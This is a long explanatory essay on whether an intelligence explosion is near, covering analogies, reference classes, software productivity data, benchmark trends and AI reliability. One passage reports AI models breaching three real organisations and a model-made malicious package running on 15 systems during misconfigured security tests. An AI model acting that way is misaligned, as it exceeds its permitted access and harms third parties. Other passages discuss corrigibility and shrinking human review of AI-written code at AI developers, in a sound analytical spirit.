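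The analogy fails Bartha's second condition as an argument that AI will explode. In a bomb, each nucleus is about as easy to split as the one before, until the material blows itself apart, whereas improvements to AI get harder to find. The analogy also doesn't support growth that speeds up from one round to the next, as an intelligence explosion is supposed to. Each generation of neutrons takes roughly as long as the last, so the reaction is extremely fast but has a steady doubling time, like software with *r* = 1.

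The same test applies to Chollet's comparison of AI with robots. If robots progress slowly because people, factories and materials do not speed up along with them, the comparison holds only to the extent that AI research depends on similarly slow inputs. How far it does is also an empirical question, which cannot be settled by the example of robots.

Another episode from nuclear physics shows what an answer might look like. During the Second World War the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, which might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more of them. But hot air also loses energy as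 radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air radiates it away. A 1946 report by Teller and two others, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that the losses exceed the gains at every temperature.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski opens *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, with this story. He says the physicists could trust their prediction because the laws governing nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. This is broadly right but slightly oversimplified. The physicists recommended further work because of the complexity of their argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", as quoted on Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history.

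Still, they could write down both sides of the balance and compare them. Nobody can yet do the same for AI, where it would mean determining whether *r* is above 1. Fission in a bomb and fusion in the air could both feed themselves, but only the fission reaction runs away. Finding a feedback loop in AI research therefore doesn't show which of the two it resembles.

### Choosing a reference class

Cegłowski writes that a strange claim can be judged on the inside view, by examining the reasons for it, or on the outside view, by setting those reasons aside and considering what kind of claim it is and how such claims usually turn out. He rejects superintelligence on both views, and on the outside view he likens its believers to a cult.

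An outside view needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases to group the new one with, and the choice of class can decide the result. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success next time as (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we group the prediction of a near-term explosion with forty prophecies that the world was about to be transformed, all of them false. The rule gives 1/42, or about 2.4%. Now suppose we group it with twelve forecasts that extended a measured technical trend by a few years, eight of which came true. The rule gives 9/14, or about 64%. Both calculations are correct, and the prediction can belong to both classes.

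A reference class is an analogy with many familiar cases instead of one, so its members should share features that affect whether the predictions being compared come true. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* gives the example of the Wright brothers. Many people before them had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights on that record would have lost. It was better to reason from physics and engineering, which determine whether an aircraft flies. This example relies on hindsight, though, and someone who had bet on every inventor with a plausible account of flight would probably have lost money too.

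A sensible compromise is to take the starting probability from the outside view and then update it on detailed evidence. Someone who starts at 2.4% and then observes something 20 times more likely if an explosion is near than if it isn't should move to about 33%. MIRI reasons this way about the objection that it would be surprising to live at a turning point in history. It argues that the probability should start low, but that enough evidence can overcome this because turning points have happened before, such as the invention of agriculture.

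### Does it matter who makes the claim?

The fact that particular people believe a claim is also outside-view evidence. A doctor's opinion about a rash is evidence because doctors usually have good reasons for such opinions. Once the doctor has explained the reasons and we have checked them, it matters much less that they came from a doctor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, summed this up in the title of a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. One piece of evidence screens off another if, once we have the first, the second adds no information.

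Screening off applies to prejudice against an idea as well as deference to authority. MIRI accepted that an idea's crankish appearance counts against it, but only until one has heard the arguments. People who expect human-level AI within a century may look as odd as people who expect UFOs to land in Greenland, but once we have heard both groups' reasons, we should judge their claims by those reasons.

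However, screening off works only to the extent that we know all the reasons and can judge them. An expert is also more likely to know of objections that an argument leaves out. With AI, outsiders often can't see all the reasons, and after Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's report still have to decide how far to trust METR. Similarly, a company's financial interest in a claim is a good reason to doubt it while the data are private, but a much weaker one after independent researchers have checked them.

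### When to distrust a convincing argument

All this favours examining arguments over relying on rules of thumb, but only if one can tell good arguments from bad ones, and often one can't. The blogger Scott Alexander described the problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so they could not all be true. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

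If false theories come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its theory (the likelihood ratio is 1), and one should keep one's original estimate. Alexander thinks most people are right to refuse to be argued into strange beliefs, since otherwise any skilled talker could persuade them of anything. Doctors similarly ignore an exciting new study until further studies back it up.

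Cegłowski applies the idea to superintelligence. He says many of its believers are so clever that they can out-argue you, so losing the argument proves little. The history of the subject partly supports him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the early case for a very fast takeoff had significant gaps, and that high confidence in it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s. Its proponents had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments, some of which later made a number of people more sympathetic to a slow takeoff. A careful reader in 2005 could have checked every published step and still been overconfident, because the best objections had not yet been published.

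Alexander admits that people who never take strange arguments seriously will not discover when something that everyone believes is wrong, so he is glad that some people do take them seriously. He himself dismisses such arguments mainly on notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about.

Distrusting clever arguments also gives less guidance on AI than on ancient history. Alexander could fall back on a consensus of professors, but AI forecasters disagree by decades, so people who reject the arguments still have to decide what estimate to start from. If they are consistent, they will distrust clever arguments against an explosion as much as those for one. They have less reason to ignore measurements, such as how much sooner a research team finishes its work with AI. If an AI system speeds up research very little, a fair trial will not show a large difference, however persuasive the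 system's makers are.

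## If printers and webcams still fail, can superintelligence be near?

Someone who cites a jammed printer as a reason to doubt superintelligence may be making any of three arguments. The crudest is that an industry that can't make a reliable printer can't make a superintelligence. A more careful one is that machines fail in ways that intelligence alone doesn't fix. The third is that if AI wrote code as well as its makers claim, we would already have better software, or at least much more of it. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

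### The reliable printer

The argument from the industry's competence has three premises:

1. A reliable printer is much easier to make than a superintelligence.
2. The technology industry has tried for decades to make one, and has failed.
3. An industry that fails at the easier task will not soon succeed at the harder one.

The second premise is doubtful, because manufacturers have little reason to try very hard. A cheap printer has to pull single sheets off a stack with rubber rollers that wear out and collect dust, and the paper varies in thickness and dampness. Manufacturers often sell the machine at little or no profit and make their money on ink, which leaves little to spend on better parts. The driver, the program through which a computer controls the printer, may be years older than the computer. Buyers can compare prices in a shop but can't see how often a model will jam in its third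 year, so a company that spends more on reliability may lose sales.

The Soviet Union is a clear counterexample to the third premise. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first human into space in 1961, while its citizens put up with shoddy household goods and waited years for a car. In 1967 the government introduced a state quality mark to encourage factories to do better. Soviet planners gave rocketry priority over consumer goods. Printer makers face different pressures, since they compete fiercely on price and Soviet factories hardly competed at all. But in both cases the quality of ordinary goods is a poor guide to what the best-funded engineers can do.

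AI companies surely have their share of careless software, and a sceptic could reply that it makes their systems fail just as it makes printers fail. But failures do less harm to these companies than to someone printing a boarding pass. The companies save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a chip breaks. Researchers can also make progress when most of their ideas fail, as long as they can easily recognise the good ones. A research method that produced one real improvement in every hundred attempts might be excellent, even though a printer with that success rate would be worthless.

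By Bayes' rule, a paper jam is only weak evidence against a near-term explosion. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office has a 99% chance of a jam this year if no explosion is near and a 97% chance if one is, since AI on the verge of an explosion might already have helped engineers improve a few printers. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98, so a jam lowers a 20% estimate that an explosion is near to about 19.7%. To halve the estimate to 10%, the chance of a jam with an explosion near would have to be 44%. The sceptic would have to believe that offices would probably stop having jams before an explosion began. That seems unlikely, since an explosion could begin inside a single company while everyone else kept their old printers.

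### The insecure webcam

In a 2016 talk on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar-sounding argument that he calls the argument from Slavic pessimism. He says people can't build anything right, not even a secure webcam. He also cites Ethereum, which he describes as an attempt to turn contract law into software. A design flaw there immediately let someone drain tens of millions of dollars. Even code that experts have audited and people have used for years can contain crippling errors.

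This argument is about safety and has no bearing on when superintelligence might arrive. Cegłowski was answering people who hoped to give an AI values that would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification, and who thought there would be only one chance to get it right. He replied that nothing in our experience with software suggests we could do it. An insecure webcam films perfectly well but is unsafe because strangers can watch. Someone who accepts Cegłowski's premise and thinks an explosion is likely has a reason to worry more about it.

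Matthew Gray, who wrote the reply for MIRI, accepted the premise too. He called it a good reason not to attempt any plan that requires developers to "solve ethics" or get everything right on the first try. Under a reasonable plan, he thought, developers would give AI systems limited tasks instead of open-ended goals, make them corrigible (so that they do not resist correction or being switched off), and design them to tolerate errors. This is a good answer to the claim that safety requires perfection, but it assumes that companies will choose limited systems. Gray conceded elsewhere in the reply that the profit motive may lead them to do otherwise if extra safety costs money or lets a competitor get ahead.

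Events in 2026 strengthened Cegłowski's case. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Misconfiguring a test is the sort of ordinary mistake Cegłowski had in mind. Gray's plan depends on barriers that keep mistakes small, and a test environment is one such barrier. The incidents also count against the printer argument, because the company that misconfigured its tests had built models capable of breaking into real organisations.

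### Faults that no one can reason away

Bryan Cantrill co-founded Oxide, which designs its own server computers. In *Intelligence is not Enough*, Cantrill (2023) argued from faults that had nearly put Oxide out of business. A new machine fails in ways its designers did not foresee and its documentation does not describe. Engineers have to experiment to find the cause, and they need resilience, teamwork, rigour and curiosity as well as intelligence to keep going through weeks of failure. Cantrill concluded that AI can help engineers but cannot engineer on its own, because computer programs lack these other qualities. He was attacking the fear that a superintelligence would invent weapons and wipe people out, and he made no forecast about AI research. His argument still matters for an intelligence explosion because building better AI is largely engineering.

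In one of his cases, the processor in Oxide's new computer would not start. The engineers followed the documented procedure for powering it up, but after 1.25 seconds of inactivity the processor went back to the beginning. They suspected the power supply, but it looked good, and improving it changed nothing. Connecting pins that should have made no difference didn't help either. After several weeks they found a bug in the firmware, or built-in software, of the chip that regulated the voltage. The chip set the voltage the processor requested but never sent a message confirming this, and the processor would not start without that message. The processor manufacturer's tool for verifying the power did not check for the message.

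Oxide could not have solved this by reading and thinking alone, because the documents and measurements all indicated that the processor should start. Cantrill also claims that a superintelligent being would not have suggested the steps that led to his team's breakthroughs, since everything it knew implied they should not work. This does not follow, because his engineers had the same information and still made progress by experimenting. An AI system that can run experiments could learn from the results too, and a better reasoner might have asked sooner what the processor was still waiting for. Resilience and curiosity helped because they led people to try another experiment and look into odd results. We can test whether an AI system does those things without deciding whether it has a character.

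Cantrill has a stronger point about how long physical work takes. On another occasion, a factory fitted the wrong component to a batch of circuit boards. The team found the mistake in about 80 minutes, but reworking about 1,200 boards took 96 hours. An instant diagnosis would have shortened the episode by just over 1%.

But fixing one of the worst bugs in the talk required no soldering. Oxide's machines were corrupting data when they installed software. Cantrill says his team added checksums, short codes that show whether data has changed, and found that the corruption was rampant. A colleague with less expertise in the area then noticed that the memory addresses involved looked alike. The processor had been loading data through a leftover entry in its map of the memory, and removing the entry fixed the problem. In principle, an AI system with access to the machine could carry out all of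 these steps.

Much of AI research resembles this case. People work on algorithms, training methods and data almost entirely on computers, where an AI system can run the experiment and read the result itself. The main physical obstacles are hardware faults, such as broken chips and bad connections, and problems that appear only when thousands of chips run together. But somebody still has to manufacture, install and repair the chips, networks and data centres. Cantrill's argument therefore has limited force against an explosion driven by software on existing hardware. It has much more force against one that needs new hardware, and against the idea that a superintelligence would transform the physical world overnight.

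Cantrill's argument would also limit a software explosion if hardware faults took up enough of the researchers' time. By Thorstad's reasoning about algorithms, if AI could not speed up 5% of the work, research as a whole could become at most twenty times faster. If it could not speed up 25%, the limit would be four times. Cantrill doesn't estimate how much of AI researchers' time goes to hardware faults, and a company that makes computers would be a bad place to measure it.

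### Where are all the new programs?

The argument about programming has the advantage that anyone can count programs. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), the software developer Mike Judge reasoned that if AI had really made developers extraordinarily productive, there should be a flood of shovelware, which is software produced quickly, in bulk and without much care. The flood would include "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the online games store. But his charts of new releases were flat at best, and he concluded that nobody was shipping more than before. To doubt on these grounds that superintelligence is near, one must also assume that an AI that barely helps with ordinary programming must be far from automating AI research.

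Judge had been an enthusiast until he read about a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Judge, who had recently guessed that AI made him about 25% faster, started timing his own work and found a median slowdown of 21%. He had too little data to tell whether AI sped him up or slowed him down, but enough to rule out a doubling of his speed.

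The developer Justin Searls replied that September in *I've got your shovelware right here* (2025). He pointed out that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when AI coding tools were becoming useful, and that only early adopters were using the newer agents. A manager had told him about a team with an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models, where none of the developers had used the account in August. Searls also described a program of his own that had taken about three hours at a computer instead of weeks, and that he would never have bothered to write by hand. That program shows that AI can be useful, but Judge was asking whether it had made developers in general much more productive. Searls's point about the dates was the better objection, because it implied that Judge's charts might soon look different.

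*The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new apps reaching Apple's App Store each year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 84% higher than a year earlier. Tilley thinks the likely cause is vibe coding, in which people describe a program to an AI and let it write the code. TechSpot (2026) reported that the store was on track for more than a million new apps in 2026, most of them apparently of the low quality that Judge had said was missing. Steam also had a record number of game releases in 2025, but the blog How To Market A Game calculated that the increase was only 11%, less than in either of the previous two years. Santo had found Judge's question compelling the previous September, but the title of his 2026 article, *The shovelware cometh*, shows that he changed his mind.

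Anyone who lowered their estimated chance of an intelligence explosion because there was no flood of new apps should now raise it again. Both changes should be small. A million carelessly made apps are good evidence that AI can write simple programs, but writing such programs has little in common with designing a better AI.

### Why more code brings so little more software

A count of apps cannot show whether people are getting more software that they want. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a paper by economists, looked more closely by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. It measured output at successive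 stages, from lines of code to finished releases. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
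| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The developers chose when to adopt AI, and they may have done so just as they were getting busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features and found no lasting effect. The figure for lines of code overstates the gain, because AI tends to write wordy code. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, since they cannot publish releases.

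Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it, and they have not sped up nearly as much as the writing has. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity shows how severe the limit is. If we give the two inputs equal weight for simplicity, output at one stage is

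*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what AI produces, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. (The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25.) Doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21%. Increasing *A* without limit raises it by only 26%.

Under the same formula, the limit would disappear if AI could also do the reviewing and releasing, because *H* would then grow along with *A*, and doubling both would double *Y*. The bottleneck therefore applies only while people still do part of the work.

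Even the programs that are released may get few users. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. Neither explanation has much to do with AI research, where software can be useful without anyone finding it in a marketplace. The data also mostly leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is what AI developers rely on for research.

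### When AI does the reviewing too

A software company that tried to double its engineers' output with AI gives some idea of what happens when people stop reviewing everything. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers up to April 2026. By then the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of this increase reflects changes that affected everyone at the company, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI was associated with a 1.46-fold increase. Stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. The company was keen to use AI tools and set no limit on spending for them, so the researchers regard their results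 as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the total, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also became less thorough. They commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

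Quality did not appear to collapse, though it should have if human review had been essential. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, as He and colleagues admit, and would miss faults that take months to appear or that make code harder to maintain. Still, the company's experience shows that a human bottleneck can depend partly on how much checking people require, and a company in a hurry can require less.

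Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could not be distinguished from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the difference may help explain why the software people complain about has hardly improved, since banks, airlines and printer makers often depend on programs that are decades old.

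AI developers still have people review code, at least in the repositories covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The paper examines 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. Throughout the period, a person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces. The rate for AI-written code was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% before coding agents came into use to below 30%, or to 40% when the comparison is limited to repositories that stayed active. Since their rate was already low before coding agents, AI cannot be the whole reason they get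 so little review. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code.

The slow growth in releases is a poor measure of how much AI helps research, because a research team can use a program as soon as it runs. But research has its own slow stages, such as choosing experiments, waiting for the computing power to run them and judging the results. Neither the economists' study of GitHub nor the study of the 802 developers measured these stages.

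## Do AI systems' elementary mistakes show that superintelligence is far off?

A chatbot's mistakes are more direct evidence about AI than a jammed printer is. Chatbots have miscounted the letters in short words, misread clocks and advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash. Some people argue that a system that fails at what a child can do cannot be close to surpassing the best humans at nearly everything.

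A system with as many elementary gaps as current AI systems have is not superintelligent. Inferring from those gaps that superintelligence is far off requires a further premise, that ability rises evenly, so a system will master the easy things before it gets near the hard ones. People who make this argument rarely state that premise.

### Where the premise comes from

The premise is roughly true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later psychologists found the same pattern across mental tests. There are exceptions, such as good mathematicians who can't recognise faces, but if an accountant couldn't count the mugs on a table, her clients would be right to worry about her sums.

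Machines have never followed this pattern. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at draughts and on some intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve. Seeing feels easy to us because our brains are well adapted to it, so how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

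Language models learn from enormous amounts of text and from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they are strongest where text is plentiful or answers are easy to check. Researchers call this uneven profile of abilities a jagged frontier. Language models have famously failed at counting letters because they receive text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so they have to rely on what they have learned about a word's spelling instead of reading it letter by letter. A person who had heard a word many times but never seen it written might also miscount its letters.

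Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney quoted in The Week, criticise the idea that machines are catching up with humans, saying there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. If they are right, we also can't use AI's elementary mistakes to measure how far off superintelligence is.

### Elementary failures in late 2026

Many well-known examples of AI systems' elementary mistakes are out of date, but the best systems still fail at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the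 time on a single try, but on average they were consistently right across repeated runs and all the variants for only 85.8% of families.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the best score on the exam, 92.4%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result itself. Still, the model OpenAI considers most useful for improving AI can't reliably read a neon sign, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability rises evenly across tasks.

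The exam also makes such failures look more common than they are. An original question qualified if any of five models got it wrong even once in four tries, which gives twenty chances to fail. If every model had only a 2% chance of getting a question wrong, and the tries were independent, the question would qualify a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Reviewers then kept the questions on which a failure would seem most absurd. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how often they arise in ordinary use. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models had made significant progress on these questions within six months.

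The mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, however, which Kelly and colleagues found was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. Vision was an even bigger problem at the start of the year. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a test called BabyVision, on which adults scored 94.1%, the best model scored 49.7%, and most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old.

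Other failures depend on which setting people use. Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială* reported that in February 2026, 42 of 53 models said someone who wanted to wash a car should walk to a car wash 50 metres away. In a small test that May, chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* found that all the GPT models it covered failed a version of this question when they had to answer at once, and all except one passed when they could reason first. People who judge AI by a chatbot's quickest answers are therefore judging something well below the best that companies have.

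### How long "AI cannot do this" has lasted

Researchers have built tests out of tasks that AI fails, which makes it possible to see how long the failures last. ARC-AGI-2, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of puzzles that require working out a rule from patterns of coloured squares. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* reported that in March 2025 the leading models scored about 1%, while a panel of more than 400 people averaged 60%. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and requires players to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

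Two other tests are hard for people too. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and human experts score about 90% on questions in their own fields.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 1%, March 2025 | 90.4%, July 2026 | 16 months |
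| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.37%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the AI company's own memory features | 38.3%, July 2026 (OpenAI's own test) | 99.9%, September 2026 | About 5 weeks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3%, January 2025 | 48.4%, February 2026 | 13 months |

The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable. The 5% in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) is for the original 50 problems, while the 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is for a corrected set of 43. ARC-AGI-3 scores also need careful interpretation, because the scoring squares a model's efficiency relative to a good human player. A model that finished every game but needed ten times as many actions as that player would score 1%.

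The two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses its history when it gets too long. These features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these features on. Some of the model's apparent failures of reasoning were therefore caused by lost memory, which engineers could reduce without changing the model.

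Explanations of why AI fails have become outdated as quickly as the scores. In May 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by two leading models and found that they could identify what single actions did but could not combine this into an understanding of the game. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes. Four months later, however, GPT-6 Astra was writing compact symbolic descriptions of each game's objects and rules, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but Astra, with its memory features, used fewer than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

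Trends were a better guide than impressions for Humanity's Last Exam. When it came out, TechRadar's *Could you pass 'Humanity’s Last Exam'?* predicted it would take "a very long time" for a language model to come close to completing it. The exam's creators thought models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The record in February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), so the creators were slightly too optimistic.

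These five rows are not a fair sample of everything AI has failed at, because people write about the tests that AI systems go on to pass, and companies work hardest on the tests people write about. So the table doesn't show that any given weakness will disappear within sixteen months, though it does show that failing a test today is weak evidence of failing it in 2028.

### What a high score leaves out

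A high score can also mislead, because a company may have trained its model on similar problems. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and the model nearly quadrupled the record on the standard set-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results on a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. These results are consistent with Anthropic having trained Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, though nobody outside the company knows what data it used.

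Even a legitimate score of 99.9% measures performance only on what the test contains. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real problems don't. The tasks METR used for its time horizons are limited in the same way. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from 2025, notes that METR rated them for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. The average for two of its task sets was 3.2 and no task was above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks also required little or no work with other people. An AI researcher's job is much more like writing a research paper than like doing these tasks.

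Current agents do struggle with messy everyday work. ShellBench, a November 2026 test, gives them errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded on all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks.

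### Small errors over long tasks

Unreliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That probability rises to about 90% if the agent is 99.9% reliable per step, and falls to about 1 in 38,000 if it is 90% reliable. An agent could therefore perform very well in a short demonstration and still be useless for a month-long project.

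Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, calls the process of making a system reliable the "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. This is why self-driving cars could impress passengers in demonstrations years before companies were willing to remove the driver.

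Someone can accept everything Karpathy says about the nines and still expect agents to handle very long tasks within a few years. An agent with 99% per-step reliability has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task it can finish at those odds is 693 steps long. Each extra nine makes the task about ten times longer, so if every nine takes the same time to achieve, task length grows exponentially. If it doubled every six months, for example, each nine would take about 20 months.

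The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Programmers run tests to find their mistakes. If an agent with 99% reliability per step noticed and repaired nine errors out of ten, its effective reliability would be 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. Even without repairing errors, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once if it tried the whole task five times (1 − 0.63⁵), provided the attempts were independent and somebody could recognise a success.

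How much retrying helps depends on the work. A laboratory can run an experiment five times and keep the best result, but a parent needs the child collected from school on the first attempt. In ShellBench, agents failed to take a school pick-up into account in 79.5% of cases. Even in research, if a fault in the measurements makes a bad idea look good, repeating the experiment will repeat the fault, and later work may build on the mistake. Compounding errors therefore limit research most where results are hard to check.

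### Always the first day at work

Patel has a different objection, which would apply even to an agent that made no elementary mistakes. In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that language models don't get better at a job by doing it, as people do. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away and giving written advice to the next student. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same complaint in 2026, in remarks quoted by The Week, when he likened current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

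Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and companies normally don't change the weights after release. What a user teaches the model stays in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. The model loses the lesson when the context is gone, unless someone or something has written it down.

Notes and condensed histories partly fix this, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. But written advice is a poor substitute for skills that people can't put into words. A company can also make learning permanent by training its next model on what the current one did, but it can do this only every few months, and only if it can tell good work from bad. An employee who learned from mistakes twice a year would be frustrating to work with, but learning that slowly might be acceptable in a research programme whose purpose is to produce the next model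 anyway.

Lasting learning would also help AI more than it helps people. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could do many jobs at once and pool what each had learned, so a model that solved the problem might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. The missing ability is therefore a reason to expect a later start, but also faster change once AI can learn this way.

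### Do the hallucination theorems set a limit?

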